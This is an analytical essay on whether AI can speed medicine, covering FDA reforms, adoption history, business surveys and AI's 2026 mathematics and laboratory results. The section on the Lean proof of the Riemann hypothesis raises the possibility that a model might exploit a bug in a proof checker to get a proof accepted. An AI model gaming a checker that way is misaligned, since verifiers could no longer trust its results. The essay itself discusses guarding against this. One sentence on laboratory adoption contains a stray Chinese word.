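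Faster review appears to have done more good than harm. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs submitted under the faster system and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused a loss of at most 56,000 years. They consider that figure an extreme upper bound, because it attributes every such withdrawal to the faster system and assumes that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

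The margin is smaller when measured in money. Philipson and Sun put the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the cost of reduced safety at most at $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, so the lowest estimate of the gain is only slightly more than the highest estimate of the cost. The 56,000-year figure also excludes harm from drugs that stayed on sale.

These studies provide little evidence about dropping trials, because after 1992 the FDA reviewed the same kind of evidence sooner, whereas Amodei and Philipson want it to accept less evidence, or a different kind. The COVID vaccines are the best example of a much faster process overall. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that their accelerated approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, partly because it helped the wider economy. Few other drugs could bring benefits that large, because few diseases shut down whole economies. The paper also notes that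 delay can endanger people, since those waiting for an approved treatment may turn to unproven and possibly unsafe ones.

### Approval before the final proof

The FDA can already approve drugs for serious conditions before anyone has shown that patients live longer or feel better. Under accelerated approval, a company can rely on a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then has to run further studies to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if those studies fail. The agency used this route for 11 of the 46 new drugs it approved in 2025.

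The leukaemia drug imatinib is the kind of case Amodei has in mind. The FDA approved it in 2001 based on blood counts, and its effect was so large that deaths from the disease fell visibly in national statistics. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, is a counterexample. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2011, a larger trial failed to confirm the benefit in 2019, and the agency withdrew approval in 2023. For those 12 years, doctors could prescribe a drug with no proven benefit. These examples show that the harm from early approval depends heavily on how soon the confirming study is finished, though two cases can't show how often early approval goes wrong.

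### The case for a second trial

The FDA long interpreted the 1962 law as requiring two good trials for each drug. If a drug does nothing, the chance that one trial will still favour it is about 250 in 10,000. The chance that two trials will both favour it is about 6 in 10,000, according to Prasad and Makary (2026) in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. How much requiring a second trial protects patients depends on how many of the drugs in trials work.

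Suppose companies put 1,000 drugs through their final trials, and each trial detects a drug that works 90% of the time.

| Drugs that really work | Trials required | Working drugs approved | Useless drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One | 90 | 22.5 |
| 100 | Two | 81 | 0.6 |
| 800 | One | 720 | 5 |
| 800 | Two | 648 | 0.1 |

If only 100 of the 1,000 drugs work and the FDA requires one trial, a fifth of the drugs it approves are useless. A second trial cuts that share to 0.7%. If 800 work, one trial achieves the same 0.7%, and a second would mainly keep 72 good drugs from patients. Amodei's argument for lighter rules is therefore sound if AI produces much better candidates.

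The regulator would have to know that drugs designed by powerful AI were better, though, and it could learn this only by watching many of them go through trials. So the first ones would probably face rules close to today's.

A second trial mainly guards against a result that arose by chance. Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's biologics centre, and Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, point out that even four trials can mislead if they all compare the drug with an outdated treatment. They acknowledge that the FDA approved ineffective and unsafe products even when it asked for two trials.

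Doctors also need information from trials that approval alone doesn't give them. A commenter on the Econlib post said he was a doctor and had chaired a department for over ten years. He asked how he would know what dose to give, or whether a new drug was better than an old one, if companies skipped the later trials. He also doubted that companies would want to skip them, because they would have no defence when patients sued. If he is right, companies would keep running many of these trials even if the FDA stopped requiring them.

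### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 Prasad and Makary announced that the FDA would by default ask for one trial plus confirming evidence, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts. They put the cost of a final-stage trial at $30 million to $150 million and predicted a surge in drug development. The agency can still ask for a second trial, for instance if the drug's mechanism is unclear or the first trial measured only a surrogate endpoint.

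Others expect less. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *One and Done*, notes that the law has allowed approval on a single trial since 1997, and Prasad and Makary themselves say single trials already supported most cancer approvals. BioCentury, in *FDA’s prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026), considers a surge unlikely. The change may also save more money than time, because one trial takes about as long as two run side by side.

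Another reform shortens the review itself. Under the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program, announced in June 2025, the FDA aims to decide on selected drugs within one or two months without lowering its standards. It had announced nine approvals by July 2026. Including about 60 days of preparation with the agency and a filing period of two or three weeks, the whole process takes roughly three and a half to four and a half months, compared with the usual 8 or 12.

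Few drugs get vouchers, and officials choose which. The consumer group CSPI (2026) found that companies with White House deals on drug prices market 10 of the 22 drugs that had received vouchers. This isn't necessarily favouritism, since affordability is one of the programme's official criteria. But in April President Trump ordered the FDA to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and six days later the agency announced three vouchers. The scheme also relies on discussions among senior officials, so it would be hard to extend to hundreds of applications a year.

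The reforms most relevant to slow trials concern the first tests in people. In the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), the official Karim Mikhail writes that Phase I trials can take up to two years in the United States but take nine months in China. He says companies often submit more data than the FDA needs because its requirements are unclear. In *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026), the FDA estimates that clearer rules on manufacturing data could save companies 6 to 12 months. The agency also proposed a pilot in which research institutions help companies prepare their applications for first trials. It formally launched the pilot in September, as Wu (2026) reported in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*.

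Mikhail compares an American maximum with what looks like a typical Chinese figure, so the usual gap is probably smaller than 15 months. Even saving 15 months would shorten the time from first human trial to approval only from ten years to 8.75. Some of the American delay comes after the FDA allows a trial to begin, while ethics boards review it, hospitals negotiate contracts and researchers look for patients.

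Competition from China still partly answers Dourado's argument. One objection to that argument is that rules that seem immovable will change once other countries visibly pull ahead, and Mikhail justifies the American reforms on those grounds.

The FDA has also been changing its rules for rare diseases, where companies can't find enough patients for large trials. *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes draft guidance from February on treatments made for individual patients. In October the agency published a wider plan for reviewing rare disease drugs. An analyst quoted in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) thought the plan might leave investors with less of a "guessing game".

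### Amodei's reply

In the February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei had already said he worried more about a jammed approval system than about state laws restricting chatbots. He suggested that drugs with very clear benefits may not need all the procedures designed for drugs with weak benefits, but did not say which trials he would drop.

Amodei is less worried that regulators will block such drugs altogether. He argued that regulators in rich countries find it hard to stop a product that is clearly the best available and worth a lot of money. His example is the sale of advanced AI chips to China. He opposes these sales and believes almost everyone in Congress has reason to, yet they continue because so much money depends on them. He worries more about poor countries, where markets work less well, and about places such as rural Mississippi that new cures might not reach.

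The chip example fits drug approval poorly. A chip company needs only permission to sell, but a drug company also needs evidence from trials, which lobbying can't produce. Drug companies have had enormous sums at stake for decades, yet the typical review has hardly become shorter since 2016.

Amodei makes a stronger case that good drugs will eventually reach patients than that they will do so quickly. He admitted to being "a little worried" that they would arrive too slowly, and his forecast allows only 5 to 10 years. A five-year delay would use up at least half of that time, even if the cure were eventually approved.

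### Whether reform could come in time

Past changes took anything from a few months to almost three decades.

| Change | How it came about | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Fees and review deadlines | Act of Congress, 1992 | Much of the effect within five years |
| Approval on a single trial | Legal from 1997, FDA default from 2026 | 29 years |
| Priority vouchers | FDA pilot, 2025 | Six months to the first approval |
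| Help with applications for first trials | FDA pilot, 2026 | Three months from proposal to launch |

The FDA can act quickly when it uses its existing powers. Many of the very effective drugs that Amodei predicts would qualify for accelerated approval or single-trial approval without a new law.

But a new commissioner can reverse the previous one's decisions. Makary had left by June 2026, when Axios (2026) reported that the FDA had reversed several high-profile decisions in a way that pleased the industry. On 1 December the agency got another acting head. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*, reports that some analysts now expect it to have no permanent one for the rest of Trump's term. A company planning a multi-year trial can't be sure that today's policy will still apply when the trial ends.

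A law would last longer. Congress renews the fee system every five years, and the current version expires at the end of September 2027. If powerful AI arrives between mid-2027 and mid-2028, as Amodei's June estimate implies, the next renewal will come too early to reflect much experience with it. The one after that would take effect in October 2032, about when the five-year version of the forecast ends. Congress could act sooner, as it did after thalidomide, but it made the rules stricter then.

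The ten-year version could still hold if reform came late. If the FDA changed its rules five years after powerful AI arrived, and the drugs were good enough for one-year trials and a two-month review, most of them could still reach patients by the tenth year. But companies would have to test five years' worth of waiting candidates, and hospitals would have to find patients for all of those trials at once.

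## The history of adoption: how fast people and organisations take up new technology

Faster drug approval would remove only one of the delays Tyler Cowen expects. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, from February 2025, Cowen wrote that much of the economy consists of government and subsidised sectors that won't adopt AI quickly or use it well. He told someone who works on AI that sitting in on a Faculty Senate meeting, where professors debate how to run their university, would convince them. Because of the Baumol effect, these slow sectors also tend to take a growing share of spending.

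Cowen expects human bottlenecks to matter more as AI improves. These include regulations, slow adopters, employees who hate AI and energy shortages. In July 2025 he gave The Economist a longer list, which adds human stupidity, missing data and "institutional sluggishness" (Marginal Revolution, *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, 2025). He compares AI to Star Trek technology that has landed in the backyard. Nobody doubts that it works, but people need time to fit it in with everything else they do.

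### The O-ring model

Cowen supports this with the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. Kremer named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, a project succeeds only if all of its several steps go right, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose AI does three steps of a project, each with an 80% chance of success, and a person does the fourth with a 50% chance. The project succeeds 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 26% of the time. If AI becomes perfect at its three steps, that rises to 50%, and only improvement in the person's step can raise it further. Such improvement also matters more than before, because raising the person's chance of success from 50% to 60% now adds 10 percentage points to the project's chance instead of about 5.

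Cowen describes a harsher version, in which the worst performer sets the result. His example is a basketball team whose weakest defender lets an opponent keep taking open shots. Under that rule, the project would have succeeded 50% of the time from the start, and perfecting AI would have added nothing. It therefore matters a good deal which version describes a laboratory. Both versions assume that a failed step ruins the project. But researchers can often notice a failure and repeat the step, in which case a step that succeeds 50% of the time takes two attempts on average instead of ruining half their projects.

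Cowen also points out that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, and infers that adding intelligence to the economy would not raise productivity dramatically. This is weaker evidence, because a scientist's salary leaves out most of what other people gain from her discoveries, and Amodei's forecast is about those gains.

Amodei could reply that powerful AI would take over the fourth step too. In Sana's podcast interview *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, Cowen answers that people will still have to persuade others, do physical work, accept legal liability and deal with politics. He expects some sectors to run on AI alone, but not most of the economy for the next 20 or 30 years.

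### Cowen's views in 2026

Cowen has hardly changed his position. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, he told a New York audience in May 2026 that government, higher education, health care and nonprofits would be "very slow to adjust". He put these sectors at 40% to 50% of American GDP, and still expected AI to add only about half a percentage point to annual growth. He is, if anything, bolder about AI itself, writing later in the year that "not much" could stop or significantly slow its advance.

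In the Sana interview he says he would raise his estimate immediately if inefficient institutions rushed to integrate AI, but he considers this highly unlikely. In many cases he expects that start-ups will have to displace the old institutions, which can take a generation.

Cowen also gives a figure for medicine, which his 2024 reply to Amodei lacked. He thinks people will cure nearly everything that kills them over about 40 years. If that would ordinarily take a century, his estimate implies that medicine will progress 2.5 times as fast as before, while Amodei expects 10 to 20 times.

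### Electricity in American factories

Cowen's favourite precedent is electricity, which he says took up to 40 years to spread, and the dates support him. Thomas Edison opened his first public power stations, in London and New York, in 1882. The economic historian Paul David, whose 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer* made the case famous, found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving machinery in American factories around 1900. They took roughly another two decades to reach half. By 1929 their share was 78%, according to Warren Devine's 1983 history of the change.

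The delay came from the way steam power had shaped factories. One big engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power down to the machines. Because shafts waste power over long distances, owners packed the machines onto several floors close to the engine. The whole system had to turn even when only one machine was in use.

Many of the first factory owners to buy electric motors replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts that drove the machines. They saved some fuel but not much else. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Then a firm could put up a lighter, single-storey building, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the others. These changes required a new or rebuilt factory, engineers who knew how to design it, and cheap power from a utility. An owner whose steam factory still ran well had little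 reason to scrap it.

Productivity growth in American manufacturing finally sped up in the 1920s. David found that total factor productivity grew about 5 percentage points a year faster between 1919 and 1929 than in the decade before, and he linked about half of the acceleration to electric motors. Other things changed at the same time, such as falling immigration and rising wages, which gave firms more reason to save labour.

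In a 2010 paper, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, so electricity was not unusually slow to spread. Newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

Utilities had to build power stations and lay cables to supply electricity, while AI reaches offices over connections they already have. Cowen himself expects AI to spread faster than electricity did. But a laboratory that wants robots to handle its samples has to rebuild the room, much as factory owners had to rebuild their factories to make good use of electricity.

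How far the precedent applies depends on whether AI is a tool. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, rather than treating it as something like a separate, highly autonomous species. The economist Robin Hanson takes a similar view in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, published on Overcoming Bias, where GPT stands for general purpose technology. He notes that many people have found it hard to get economic value from AI, because that takes much more than a system that can use language and is available online. But Amodei's powerful AI, unlike an electric motor, could at least draw up plans for redesigning a factory.

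### The productivity J-curve

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed a theory of why a useful technology can seem useless for years. They call it the productivity J-curve because measured productivity first dips and then rises.

A firm with 100 employees might produce 100 units a month. It buys a new technology and assigns ten people to redesign the work around it. Output falls to 90 units with the same payroll, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The ten people are developing a valuable new way of working, but statisticians do not count it as output. When the redesign is finished, all 100 employees return to production and make 120 units. Measured productivity is now overstated, because the accounts leave out the earlier investment that made the gain possible.

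Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated in 2021 that American productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% above the official level if statisticians had counted the intangible investments that went with computer hardware and software.

Under the theory, productivity could be flat either because firms are still investing in the technology or because the technology doesn't do much. Evidence that firms are reorganising their work would help to show which explanation is right.

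The computer precedent is also less encouraging than it seems. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, notes that American productivity has had only one burst of fast growth since the 1970s. Output per hour rose by about 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s before growth slowed. If AI followed the same pattern, most of the gains could come after Amodei's window.

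### Amodei's reply

In the February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei accepted that adoption takes time, but he expected AI to spread much faster than any previous technology, though "not infinitely fast". He described one fast exponential in the ability of AI models and another, which follows it, in their spread through the economy.

His main evidence is Anthropic's revenue, which has grown about tenfold a year. It went from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9 or $10 billion in 2025. He said the company added another few billion in January 2026, though he expected growth to slow somewhat during the year.

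That growth is extraordinary for a company of any size and is good evidence that customers want the product, but it is weaker evidence about the economy as a whole. A company that starts from zero can multiply its sales several times while reaching only the keenest buyers, and Amodei's leading example, Claude Code, is a tool for programmers, who face very few obstacles to using it. Revenue also measures what customers buy, and purchases of electric motors were a poor guide to when factories would become more productive.

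Amodei said a developer can start using Claude Code almost at once, and that individual enthusiasts and start-ups adopt new features many months before, for example, a large food company. The large company's lawyers have to approve the tool, and it has to pass security and compliance checks. Its leaders have to decide that spending $50 million makes sense, explain why to the managers below them, and plan how to introduce the tool to 3,000 developers. Amodei said many companies were taking shortcuts in their usual purchasing process because the tool was so useful.

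Amodei's spending also reflects his belief in a delay. Data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic has to order computing capacity long before it knows its revenue. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and Amodei could in theory commit to $1 trillion of computing a year for five years. But he said nothing could then save the company from bankruptcy if revenue came to only $800 billion, so he buys much less.

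This caution shows that he takes slow adoption seriously, although he was also cautious because powerful AI might arrive a year later than he expects. Once it exists, he thinks it could bring in trillions of dollars within a year or two. He accepted that this could take five years, but was sceptical that it would. He would add another year or two for robots.

### Whether slow adoption is an excuse

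Patel told Amodei that diffusion is "cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do something. Companies hire people all the time, and workers worldwide earn more than $50 trillion a year in wages, even though hiring is risky and new employees take months to become useful. He argued that an AI should be much easier to take on, because it can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, its copies can share what they learn, and an employer can copy a model that already works well. If companies still prefer people, Patel concluded, AI must lack something that people have.

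Patel thinks the ability AI models lack is learning on the job. He has tried for years to build AI tools for his podcast, for tasks such as picking the best clips from a transcript. The models do the work fairly well, but he cannot coach them over time as he would an employee, so he still hires people.

Amodei partly conceded the point, saying that AI was clearly not yet a country of geniuses and that everyone in Washington would know if it were. But he insisted that some of the delay has nothing to do with the models. His best support is a comparison of start-ups with large companies. Both can buy the same version of Claude Code, so its limitations cannot explain a gap of many months between them.

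The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas also reject the comparison with new employees, arguing in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) that AI differs from adding a million new workers to the economy. They believe AI's capabilities are already exploding, but expect this to affect growth only with "long and variable lags". Patel's argument still limits what anyone can infer from current adoption figures. Firms' slow progress with today's AI partly reflects its weaknesses, so a much more capable AI might spread faster.

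### What firms had done by late 2026

Surveys differ widely on how many firms use AI, but agree much more closely that it has changed them little. The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 117,000 responses to a longer questionnaire from last winter. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp) reports on a Gallup survey of 23,717 American employees in February. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *The companies getting the most from AI are rethinking how work gets done* (Estrada, 2026) covers a survey by the consultancy McKinsey.

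| Survey | Use of AI | Effect on the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Bonney and colleagues | 18% of US firms | 57% of users apply it to three business functions or fewer |
| Kemp | 41% of employees say their employer has adopted it | About 10% of those strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done |
| Yotzov and colleagues | 69% of firms | About 90% of executives report no effect on jobs or productivity over three years |
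| Estrada | Nearly all companies | 37% have seen an effect on profits |

Much of the variation in the middle column comes from whom the surveys ask and how. Large firms use AI more, for example, so the Census figure rises from 18% to 32% when *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights firms by number of employees. Only about 10% of businesses answered the longer Census questionnaire, and those that did may not be typical.

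Businesses' use of AI is growing quickly. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the Census data, shows the share of all US businesses using AI rising from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption roughly matched firms' own plans in the first half of 2025. In 2026 adoption exceeded the roughly 22% that firms had expected by the autumn.

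At that pace, half of American businesses would use AI by the end of 2029. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives the Census share as 3.7% in September 2023, so the rise would have taken roughly six years. Electric motors took two decades to make a similar gain. The comparison favours AI, because a firm counts as a user if it has used AI for anything in the past two weeks, while the figures for motors measure how much of the work they did. The Census Bureau also broadened its question in November 2025, which raised the numbers. Even so, Amodei seems to be right that firms are buying AI faster than they bought earlier technologies.

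The data fit less well with Amodei's picture of small firms leading the way. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculates that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI by October, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50. But most small firms are businesses such as restaurants and builders, not the technology start-ups Amodei had in mind. Large firms are also ahead with AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report that 40% of organisations with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%.

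Firms have been much slower to reorganise around AI than to adopt it. In *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck (2026) reports executives saying that most companies have given workers access to AI but haven't worked out what to do next. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, call adoption "widespread but shallow" because in most of the occupations and tasks where AI is used, fewer than half of workers use it. In the Census data, 95.7% of firms said last winter that AI had not changed how many people they employed.

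Firms that reorganise their work around AI seem to benefit. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. These companies are Anthropic's own customers, but Bonney and colleagues found a similar pattern in the national data. Firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in changing their operations tended to do better commercially, and were also more likely to have cut jobs. This does not prove that reorganising improves performance, because well-run firms may be better at both business and using AI.

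This resembles the years when factories had electric motors but kept their old drive shafts. In Gallup's survey, 65% of employees at firms that had adopted AI said it had made them more productive. Yet Frey reports that American labour productivity grew by only 0.2% in the year to the end of 2025, on a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effects of running people and machines harder. A J-curve could explain the gap if employees were using the time they save to redesign their work. Cowen's simpler explanation is that someone who used to spend four hours on a memo now needs ten minutes with Claude and takes the rest of the time as leisure.

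Health care has kept up with other sectors in using AI, despite Cowen's low opinion of it. According to Kent Applied's figures, use among health care and social assistance businesses rose from 18.1% to 27.6% in under a year, slightly ahead of the average. But that category includes dentists, nursing homes and nurseries, so the figures are a poor guide to hospitals. Use in laboratories is even harder to判断 from such data, because the Census puts independent ones in the same sector as law firms and consultants, while a drug company's own laboratory may count as manufacturing. Laboratories combine professional work like that of law firms, whose sector is one of the heaviest users of AI, with production work, which is one of the functions where firms use it least.

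### From an approved medicine to a treated patient

Amodei's medical forecast depends less on reorganisation than his economic one does. A doctor can prescribe a new pill without redesigning the hospital, and Amodei argues, reasonably, that medicines generally come into use once regulators have approved them. The adoption of electricity is therefore a poor guide to how drugs spread.

Hepatitis C is a good test, because its treatment is as clearly effective as the ones Amodei predicts. Since about 2014, doctors have been able to cure more than 95% of patients with a few months of pills. Yet the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that only about a third of Americans diagnosed between 2013 and 2022 had cleared the infection by the end of 2022. The first of the new drugs cost $84,000 per course, insurers restricted who could have it, and many infected people felt well enough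 not to seek treatment. A smarter drug designer would not have solved any of these problems, although cheaper manufacturing might have helped with the first two.

Coverage matters so much because a treatment's overall effect is its effectiveness multiplied by its coverage, as in the O-ring model. A treatment that saved 98% of the cancer patients who took it but reached only 80% of those who needed it would cut deaths by 78%, well short of Amodei's 95%.

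In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei guessed that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within the same 5 to 10 years. He was more cautious with Patel. He said the world has had a polio vaccine for 50 years (in fact about 70) and still hasn't eradicated the disease, despite the efforts of the Gates Foundation and others. He regards polio as the most difficult case, and gave COVID-19 as a faster one, saying the vaccine took a year and a half to reach everyone.

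A year and a half after the first Covid-19 vaccinations, fewer than one in five people in low-income countries had received a dose. Price is not the only obstacle to adoption. A packet of sugar and salts that prevents children from dying of diarrhoea costs very little, and health agencies have promoted it since the 1970s, but fewer than half of the children who need it get it.

The record on HIV treatment is more favourable to Amodei. Doctors learned in 1996 that combinations of drugs could keep patients alive. By the end of 2003 only about 400,000 people in low- and middle-income countries were taking them. Then American and international funds began to pay for treatment on a large scale, while competition from generic manufacturers cut the price from more than $10,000 a year to a few hundred dollars or less. By 2011 about 8 million people were on treatment, a little over half of those eligible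 at the time.

Half of the benefit therefore came about eight years after the funding arrived, which is within Amodei's range, but 15 years after the discovery. To match his guess, donors would have to start paying almost as soon as the new drugs existed, and do so for many diseases at once.

Amodei's economic hopes for poor countries are more ambitious. In the 2024 essay he described a "dream scenario" in which their economies grow by 20% a year, half of it from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. At that rate an economy becomes 2.5 times as large in five years and 6.2 times in ten. China, one of the great success stories of the past century, managed about 10% a year. Amodei presents this scenario as a goal and not a forecast, and the half that comes from better decisions depends on governments taking the AI's advice.

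Comin and another economist, Martí Mestieri, found that new technologies now reach poor countries much sooner after reaching rich ones than they did two centuries ago. But the gap between rich and poor countries in how widely people use them after they arrive has grown. Amodei told Patel that he worries about a similar gap with AI, in which Silicon Valley and places with close ties to it could grow by 50% a year while the rest of the world grows not much faster than it does now.

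## Results since 2024: mathematics, laboratory science and drug development

Since 2024, AI has produced results that can be compared with the forecasts, and these are more direct evidence than electric motors or older medicines. Benjamin Jones expects the largest speedups in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, so mathematics should have sped up most and medicine least. This is roughly what has happened, although the evidence from mathematics is much better than that from laboratories and trials.

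### Mathematics

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first fairly famous problem solved by a language model. Much bigger results came over the next half-year, a period that Williams (2026) calls "possibly terrifying" in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. OpenAI solved ten more open problems over the summer. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the computing needed to find all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 at customer prices. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize.

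On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

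That success rate matters little when attempts take little computing. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chatbot service. A biologist with the same success rate would have to run about eleven experiments, each lasting weeks or months, to get one that worked.

The most famous result came from Anthropic. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the irregular spacing of the prime numbers to the points where a certain function equals zero, and guessed that all of these points, apart from some easily found ones, lie on a single line. Mathematicians had tried to prove this guess, known as the Riemann hypothesis, for more than 160 years (Yates 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a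 proof that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check whether each step follows from the ones before.

Volunteers certified the proof a day later. Their statement, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes four checks:

- The statement is the right one. It comes from Mathlib, a shared library of computer-readable mathematics, and experts had already vetted it.
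- The code runs. Dozens of people compiled it without errors. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, counted 175,187 separate modules.
- The code proves that statement and not a slightly different one. Two independent programs compared them.
- Every step is valid. Several independently written checkers accepted the whole proof, one of them in about 28 minutes by Sutherland's record.

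The last check needed extra care because a machine had written the proof. AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that some people wondered whether a model might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen a model do this without being asked, but had just built a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

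Some mathematical proofs used to take years to check. Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, in 1998. Referees reported in 2003 that they were 99% certain it was right, and Hales and his collaborators finished a fully computer-checked version only in 2014. Jones pointed out in 2025 that researchers have to add checking to their tasks when one mistake can ruin a project, and that AI able to verify its own work could take over more of those tasks. Mathematicians now have such AI, at least for proofs written in Lean, but drug developers do not, because only testing a drug in patients can show whether it works.

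### What the proofs are worth

A proof that nobody understands achieves only part of its purpose. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran past 250,000 pages. The mathematician Terence Tao had told Dwarkesh Patel in March that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them should require new mathematics. The proof's 17 million lines may contain some, but nobody has yet been able to tell.

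Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, argued in April that mathematics exists to produce understanding, not just theorems. Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a company, once announced a theorem on the last slide of a talk and never wrote out the proof. He hoped that someone younger would build a theory around it, but his claim to the result removed their reason to try. AI could remove that incentive for hundreds of problems at once.

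It is also unclear how much time AI saved, which is Amodei's measure of progress. Tao had recently speculated that even an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might not come until 2050, in which case AI would have saved at least 24 years. But Williams reports that hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician, Ravi Vakil, released a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it. If the proof is correct, AI saved almost no time on the problem.

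AI's results in mathematics have impressed economists but have not changed their views on the economy. Moll and Imas cited the Navier–Stokes solution in September as a sign of how fast AI was advancing, but they still thought economic growth above 10% a year was extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and that 4% to 5% was a more reasonable expectation.

Joshua Gans was struck by an open letter in which 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the top prize in mathematics, objected to how AI companies were approaching the subject. In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, Gans (2026) compares working on a problem to looking for a book in a library, where people often found a more interesting one beside it. Online search ended those chance discoveries. By the same logic, mathematicians who no longer struggle with a problem may miss what they would have found while working on it.

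Dan Davies, a writer and former Bank of England economist, objects to treating a sudden advance as the start of permanent fast growth. If AI replaced every lawyer by 2030, it couldn't repeat that gain in 2031. In *mathematics and compounding*, Davies (2026) suspects that AI may soon solve practically every problem mathematicians now find interesting. Progress would then depend on people finding new ones. AI could come up with new problems itself, but people might not understand the questions or the answers.

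About 90% of OpenAI's 4,000 problems were still unsolved in October, so the supply was not about to run out. Davies's argument also weakens forecasts of economic growth more than it weakens Amodei's medical forecast, because Amodei predicts that a fixed amount of progress will arrive early, and a disease only has to be cured once.

Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) raised the hope that these abilities could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. The astrophysicist Adam Frank is more doubtful. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026), he points out that people gave the models both the problems and the record of earlier attempts. A cancer researcher usually has to work out which question to ask, and then produce the data to answer it.

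### AI in the laboratory

A test that Google ran in early 2025 shows the difference between proposing a hypothesis and confirming it. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent about a decade working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Google's AI co-scientist, which proposes hypotheses, took two days to suggest the team's unpublished answer. New Scientist later reported that the system had used an earlier paper by the team that contained a key part of the answer. Penadés said that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved years. The team would still have needed to run experiments to confirm it.

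Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford found in 2024 that experts rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. In a 2025 follow-up, they randomly assigned ideas from both sources to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out. Reviewers' scores then fell much further for the AI's ideas than for the human ones. The projects were all about language models, so this gap appeared even in a field where experiments run on computers.

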